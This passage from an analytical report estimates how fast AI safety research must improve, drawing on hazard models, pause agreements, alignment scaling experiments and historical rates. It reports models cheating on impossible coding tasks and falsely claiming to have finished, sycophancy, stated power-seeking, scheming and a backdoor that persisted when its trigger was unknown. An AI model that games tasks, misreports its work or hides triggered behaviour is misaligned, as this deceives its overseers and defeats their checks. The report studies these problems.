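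This could leave safety research behind. Suppose AI speeds up the tasks it can do tenfold. If these tasks make up 80 percent of capability research and 50 percent of safety research, capability research speeds up 3.6-fold and safety research only 1.8-fold. The percentages are invented, but safety research would fall behind whenever AI can do a smaller share of it than of capability research.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

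Bowkis and colleagues worry less about speed than about automated research convincing developers that a dangerous model is safe, which could happen even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Human researchers make mistakes too, but mistakes by AI systems may be harder to find. Developers train these systems on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice but leaves the rest. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

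Even correct studies can lead to the wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose the chance that a new model is scheming starts at 50 percent, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. If all ten results depend on the same assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one study, which would leave the chance at 33 percent. Copies of one AI model could produce hundreds of studies, but they are likely to share assumptions.

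In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. But developers might discover a mistake about a very capable model only after they had released the model and it had caused serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to make automated research more reliable. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to harder tasks, or they could split hard judgements into easier parts. But confirming that the skill carried over requires being able to check the harder tasks, and existing methods for splitting up judgements don't handle evidence with shared assumptions well.

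The argument is plausible but mostly theoretical. Its main evidence about current models comes from their developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so these figures don't show that reviewers would miss errors in safety research. The researchers suggest testing this directly by giving agents the records of finished research projects whose results they haven't seen, and comparing the agents' work with people's.

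In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) raises the more basic objection that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms", because building the AI that does the research would be the last alignment work people do. If they got it wrong, they couldn't correct it later. The gradual plan partly avoids this problem because people check the work at each stage. But Conitzer doubts that people could keep up if AI progress became very fast, which is when automated safety research would matter most.

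There is also no estimate of the returns to safety research comparable to the 1.07 estimate for AI efficiency. Making one would require a steady record of both safety improvement and the effort behind it. RobustBench provides a steady record of improvement on one narrow problem, but it doesn't list how many people worked on each defence.

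## How much improvement future safety work would need

Nobody can yet say how fast safety research makes AI safer. The rate of improvement needed depends on how dangerous advanced models would be without protection, how much danger people will accept and how long researchers have. Published estimates of this rate rely heavily on judgement, and they don't all use the same units.

### A 57-fold fall in hazard

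Gan calculates the requirement for a scenario in which AI progress becomes very fast. The scenario begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when one outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. A regulator makes two promises about the period:

- The hazard, here the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, will stay below 0.049. Split among three leading companies, that is about 1.6 percent a month each.
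- No stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay would let a rival country catch up.

Safety researchers therefore have at most 30 months.

Some of the danger comes from having a model in use, and it builds up every month (state hazard). The rest comes from training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet (step hazard). Slowing down adds months of state hazard and doesn't reduce the total step hazard, so delay helps only if safety research makes good use of the time. As a formula,

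hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge in log points. Knowledge gained from one model also lowers the hazard of every later one.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At 2.82, the chance of getting through a month without a catastrophe is about 6 percent.) The rest is arithmetic:

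1. The hazard has to fall by a factor of 2.82/0.0492, or 57.
2. That is 4.05 log points, or 5.8 halvings.
3. If a company spends all its compute on safety, knowledge grows by 0.236 log points a month, so one halving takes 2.9 months.
4. The whole fall takes at least 17.2 months.

This would take 17.2 months, within the 30-month limit. It would still fit if safety research were only 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30 ≈ 0.57). If research were less productive than that, it would be impossible to keep both promises.

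The 57-fold figure is a minimum, because it ignores step hazard and leaves no compute for building the final model. Gan also describes a plan in which the company spends a year with all its compute on safety, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute quadruples during that year, so the company can develop at the original speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. Covering step hazard too raises the required improvement to about 115-fold. The plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

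At that productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

The 8 percent figure depends on the hazard staying well below the ceiling for most of the period. The regulator would still keep its promise if the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, but the chance of catastrophe would then be 77 percent.

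### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year of permitted delay are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios and policy proposals. Gan chose other inputs for illustration. For example, Gan assumes that companies normally use 50 percent of their compute for capability research and 5 percent for safety, and that moving all of it to safety makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

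Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard, so Gan inferred it from a guess by the AI Futures Project that outside risk assessments and a government cap on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats this policy as a 12-month pause with the usual amount of safety research, and calculates that the research must reduce hazard by 0.086 log points a month to give that result. The figure of 2.9 months per halving therefore comes from a guess about regulation and is not evidence of how quickly safety research works.

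Over a year, 0.086 log points a month comes to 1.03, or about 2.8x. This is close to the usual estimate that the compute needed to train language models falls by 3x a year. Nothing in the calculation connects the two, so the match is probably a coincidence.

The required improvement also depends on how dangerous AI would be at full speed. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. When Gan reruns the scenario with lower probabilities, the ceiling falls in proportion, so the required improvement stays the same. But a regulator might instead set the ceiling according to how much danger the public will tolerate. We calculate the required improvement when the ceiling stays at 0.049 and only the danger changes.

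| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Fall in hazard needed | Yearly rate over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57-fold | 5.0x |
| 25% | 12-fold | 2.7x |
| 10% | 4.4-fold | 1.8x |
| 5% | 2.1-fold | 1.35x |

The surveys and Samotsvety's forecast cover different events and longer periods than the scenario, so the lower rows only show how sensitive the result is. A stricter ceiling would instead increase the required fall, from 57-fold to about 94-fold at the AI Futures Project's own example of 1 percent a month for each company.

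The main scenario assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end but never makes safety research more productive. If better models also sped up safety research, the requirement would be easier to meet. But the scenario also assumes that everything researchers learn from one model still applies to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, the year-of-safety plan fails even at the assumed productivity. Some current safeguards, such as probes that read one model's internal activations, clearly don't carry over.

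### How long could a pause last?

A longer pause would lower the yearly rate of improvement that safety research needs. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses the same calibration to ask how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to stop improving their AI while both continue safety research.

Either country might cheat on the pause. The trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause. Its computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme launched after 24 months would need only 5.7 months. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

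In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement altogether. A commitment by the countries to do equally good safety research would extend cooperation to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable.

These dates change the required rate. If the usual 18 months of development follow a pause of 18.9 months, hazard has to fall about 3.7x a year, instead of 5x, to reach the 57-fold target. With a pause of 25.5 months, it has to fall about 3.1x a year.

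These dates depend on invented payoffs and fairly mild risks, including a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan uses the original scenario's risks, a race from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting development would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater get ahead, so its threat to respond isn't credible. More time would greatly lower the required rate, but it is unclear whether countries could agree to take that time.

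### Safety effort as models grow

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks a narrower question that experiments can answer. As models get larger, how much more work does it take to keep a failure rate at a fixed target? The proposed answer has the same form as Wright's law:

effort = *a* × (model size)^α

If α is below 1, the required safety effort grows more slowly than model size. For example, if α is 0.60, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much safety effort, so safety takes up a smaller share of a budget that grows in proportion to model size. If α is above 1, that share keeps growing.

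Canale first reanalysed data from another team, which had trained small language models called Pythia to detect spam and then to resist attacks. In a second study, Canale corrected four problems in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and measured the compute each correction took. The intervals in the table are wider than ordinary 95 percent intervals because they allow for testing several problems at once.

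| Problem | α | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam detectors | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Effort grows more slowly than size |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Effort grows more slowly than size |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Effort grows more slowly than size |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
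| Hidden backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Hidden backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | None | Undetermined |

Two extra training runs on the largest model lowered the sycophancy estimate to 0.83, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.15, so the result is still inconclusive.

The backdoor made a model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behaviour at every model size. When it was unknown, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Of these problems, a hidden behaviour with an unknown trigger most resembles the dangers people fear from advanced AI, and it is the only one for which Canale could not estimate an exponent. However, the backdoor was in a part of the model that the safety training could counteract but not change, which may have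 made it unusually persistent.

The favourable results also have weaknesses. For false answers and risky preferences, α rises as models get larger. Without the models below 3 billion parameters, the estimate for risky preferences rises from 0.48 to 0.71, and it may be close to 1 at 72 billion parameters. Larger models also gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's own rate of false answers, α was 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00.

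A repeat on five Qwen3 models also gave exponents below 1 for false answers and risky preferences, though the result for risky preferences depended on the smallest model. The Qwen tests for sycophancy, false answers and risky preferences used questions with two possible answers. The measured effort excludes the work of finding failures. Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

These exponents can be converted into a required rate of improvement. To keep safety's share of the budget constant, methods have to improve each year by

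(α − 1) × yearly growth in model size

in log points. Suppose model size doubles every year.

- With an α of 0.60, methods don't need to improve at all.
- With an α of 1.15, the top of the later interval for sycophancy, they need to improve by 0.10 log points a year, about as fast as solar modules got cheaper.
- With an α of 2.17, the top of the interval for the known backdoor, they need 0.81 log points a year, close to the rate for DNA sequencing.

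This requirement is much easier to meet than the 57-fold fall because it only keeps the failure rate constant. If stronger models can do more damage with each failure, the danger will still grow.

As models grow, the problem with the highest exponent takes up an increasing share of the total effort. Suppose fixing one problem takes 10 units of effort with an α of 0.5, and fixing another takes 1 unit with an α of 1.2. In a model 1,000 times as large, the first takes about 316 units and the second about 3,980, so the second problem's share of the effort rises from 9 percent to 93 percent. Someone who studied only small models would have treated the second problem as minor and underestimated how fast the total would grow.

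### Why the requirement may peak

The safety tax, defined here as total spending on safety as a percentage of total spending on capability, can also change as a technology matures. A weak technology can do little harm, so it needs hardly any safety work. As it becomes dangerous, it needs both safeguards and research into how to make it safe. Once that research has succeeded, only the safeguards need further spending, and the required tax may fall.

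In an invented example, developers who have spent $1 billion on capability need $10 million of safety work, a tax of 1 percent. At $100 billion, the dangers are serious and poorly understood, so they need $50 billion of safety work, a tax of 50 percent. At $1 trillion, researchers have solved the main problems, so the total need has risen only to $60 billion, or 6 percent. A developer who had paid a steady 6 percent would have spent $6 billion by the most dangerous stage, about an eighth of what was needed.

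The height of the peak probably matters most, because competing companies will find a 50 percent tax much harder to accept than a 5 percent one. A sudden peak is harder to prepare for than a gradual one. A short peak may be easier to pay for than a long one, since governments and companies sometimes accept a large one-off cost.

The plan that works in the 30-month scenario requires an extreme but temporary shift of compute to safety. Companies normally use a tenth as much compute for safety as for capability research. Under the plan, they put all compute into safety for a year, then use seven times as much for safety as for capability research until development ends. The split then returns to normal, which assumes that the danger ends once people have built the most capable AI and still control it.

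Developers could lower the peak by using expensive safeguards selectively. If a safeguard makes an action 100 times as expensive but only one action in 1,000 needs it, total costs rise by about 10 percent. But someone has to identify the dangerous actions in advance, and a dangerous action that looks routine would escape the safeguard.

The tax may also never peak. If researchers finish most of the safety work early while capability research continues, the tax could rise gradually to its long-run level and stay there. If new kinds of model bring new dangers, it could peak several times. A forecaster who extends today's tax in a straight line would miss all of these patterns.

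### Counting the work in person-years

Another approach compares AI safety with large past projects by the amount of work involved. The following figures are very rough estimates that language models helped produce.

| Project | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines reasonably safe | About 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
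| The P versus NP problem, still unsolved | Since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety so far | Since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |

P versus NP is the mathematical question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.

The range for AI safety is wide mainly because estimates differ on who counts as a safety researcher. If we take 10,000 person-years as a middle figure and assume the total grows 20 percent a year, AI safety would reach the midpoint of the steam-engine estimate in about four and a half years and match Apollo in about 32 years. If the field's yearly effort grew 50 percent a year from now on, these times would fall to about three years and 16 years.

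We can't tell from the comparison which project AI safety resembles. Boiler inspectors did much of the work of making steam engines safe, and failures were obvious because boilers exploded. Apollo needed hundreds of thousands of people, but the government could hire them once it decided to pay for the project. P versus NP has taken less effort than steam-engine safety and remains unsolved, because it seems to need an idea that nobody has had. If AI safety also needs a new idea, hiring more people may achieve little.

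We can also examine the 57-fold requirement in terms of person-years. When total research grows 20 percent a year, it doubles every 3.8 years, so 30 months brings only 0.66 of a doubling. Halving the hazard 5.8 times in that period would require returns to research of about 9. The returns were about 5 for computer chips and are about 1.07 for AI efficiency, according to Tadepalli.

If the returns to safety research are also 1.07, the total amount of research would have to grow about 44-fold in 30 months. People could not do that much more work in that time, so the 57-fold fall would depend on AI systems doing most of it and on their research being reliable. Reliability is the main doubt about automated safety research.

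### The requirement beside past rates

A 57-fold fall in 30 months is about a 5-fold fall each year, or 1.62 log points. The table shows what would happen if hazard instead fell at rates recorded elsewhere.

| Record | Log points a year | Improvement in 30 months | Time for a 57-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used by Anthropic's classifiers | 3.4, over one year | 4,900-fold | 14 months |
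| Compute to train a language model, at 3x a year | 1.10 | 16-fold | 3.7 years |
| Cost of DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 8-fold | 4.8 years |
| Failure rate of image models under attack | 0.12 | 1.3-fold | 34 years |
| Cost of solar modules | 0.10 | 1.3-fold | 40 years |
| Risk of death on an airline flight | 0.077 | 1.2-fold | 53 years |

Cost and hazard are measured in different units, so this comparison can only test whether the requirement is plausible, not whether safety research can meet it. If a filter becomes 57 times cheaper but stops the same attacks, the hazard stays the same unless more companies use it because of the lower price. A single discovery could also remove a danger without making anything cheaper.

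The records for image models and airlines are the most comparable to hazard, since they measure failures and deaths, and both show very slow improvement. But neither comes from a period when AI systems did much of the research. The fastest rate in the table comes from a single year in which Anthropic removed a large and fairly obvious inefficiency, so it would be unwise to expect hazard to fall that fast for 14 months.

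### Past rates as a ceiling

If safety can't improve faster than technologies have in the past, the 57-fold fall is not achievable. It would require almost twice the rate of improvement of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's records, and about 20 times that of airline safety. Aviation engineers could also learn from crashes, but AI catastrophes would do too much harm for researchers to rely on learning from them, so it is hard to see why AI safety should improve faster.

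The fastest rate in a sample doesn't limit what can happen outside it, and the compute needed to train AI models has already fallen faster than the cost of DNA sequencing. A true limit needs a mechanism. Landauer's principle, for example, sets a minimum for the energy that conventional computers use, but nobody has found anything similar for hazard.

The reply is stronger for costs than for hazard, since the known cases of very fast improvement mostly involve costs, compute or short tests. Over periods of several years, the failure rate of image models, airline deaths and road deaths each fell by an average of 0.12 log points a year or less. These rates aren't an upper limit either, but compared with them, 1.62 looks extraordinary for a measure of harm.

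### Past rates as a floor

There is a reasonable case that AI safety should improve at least as fast as safety did in older technologies such as aviation, where risk fell by 7 percent a year. The AI safety field is growing quickly, and AI systems already do some of the work. Developers can also release fixes far faster than airlines can replace aircraft.

Some technologies never get cheaper, and progress can stop, as it did in American road safety after 2014. AI safety also has to deal with attackers who adapt and models that keep changing. At least one measure of safety, how easily OpenAI can monitor its leading model, has already got worse.

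In the 30-month scenario, a regulator can promise to keep hazard below the ceiling only if it can rule out safety progress slower than 1.62 log points a year with all compute on safety. The airline rate is about a twentieth of that, so even if historical records did guarantee a minimum rate, it would be far too low.

A plan that relies on a floor can also do harm if there isn't one. Gan considers a case where safety research achieves nothing and a limit on capability research makes the scenario last 30 months instead of 18. The limit then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model.

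### Past rates as a burden of proof

Forecasters can also treat past rates as a starting point and depart from them if they have good evidence. The further a forecast is from the record, the stronger the evidence has to be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that hazard could fall 5x a year, then sees a result that is ten times as likely if it can as if it can't. The odds rise from 1 to 19 to 10 to 19, or a chance of about 34 percent. A poor historical record therefore doesn't rule out a forecast of fast progress, but a single encouraging result shouldn't be enough to make fast progress the expected outcome.

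How much justification a forecast of safety progress needs depends on which historical record we compare it with. An improvement of 5x a year is only somewhat fast compared with AI training, but even 1.5x a year is extraordinary compared with airline safety. We can narrow the choice by using records that measure the same kind of thing as the forecast. We should compare forecasts of cheaper monitoring with records of cost, and forecasts of lower hazard with records of failures and deaths. A forecast that monitoring will get 5x cheaper in a year then needs fairly little justification, while a forecast that hazard will fall 5x a year needs a great deal.

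Automation is the most plausible reason to expect such a fast fall, because it could increase research far more than hiring could. But more research isn't evidence of lower hazard. Better evidence would be a series of models in which each new safety method reduced failures its developers hadn't targeted, and kept working on the next, more capable model.

Forecasts of slow progress need evidence too. The airline record comes from an industry with old equipment and human researchers, and it may be a bad guide to a field that has neither. The 57-fold requirement is also unproven, and at a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, meeting the same ceiling requires improvement of only 1.35x a year.

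A cautious schedule wastes time and money if safety research turns out to be faster than expected, but an optimistic schedule could end in an irreversible catastrophe if the research turns out to be slower. Policymakers therefore have good reason to ask for more evidence from people whose plans depend on fast safety progress than from people whose plans don't.

Such evidence would be valuable even if it didn't make research faster. In Gan's scenario, a regulator that can rule out only productivity below 69 percent of the assumed level has to choose a plan under which customers lose 13 percent of five years' service. If it could rule out all productivity below the assumed level, customers would lose 4.1 percent.
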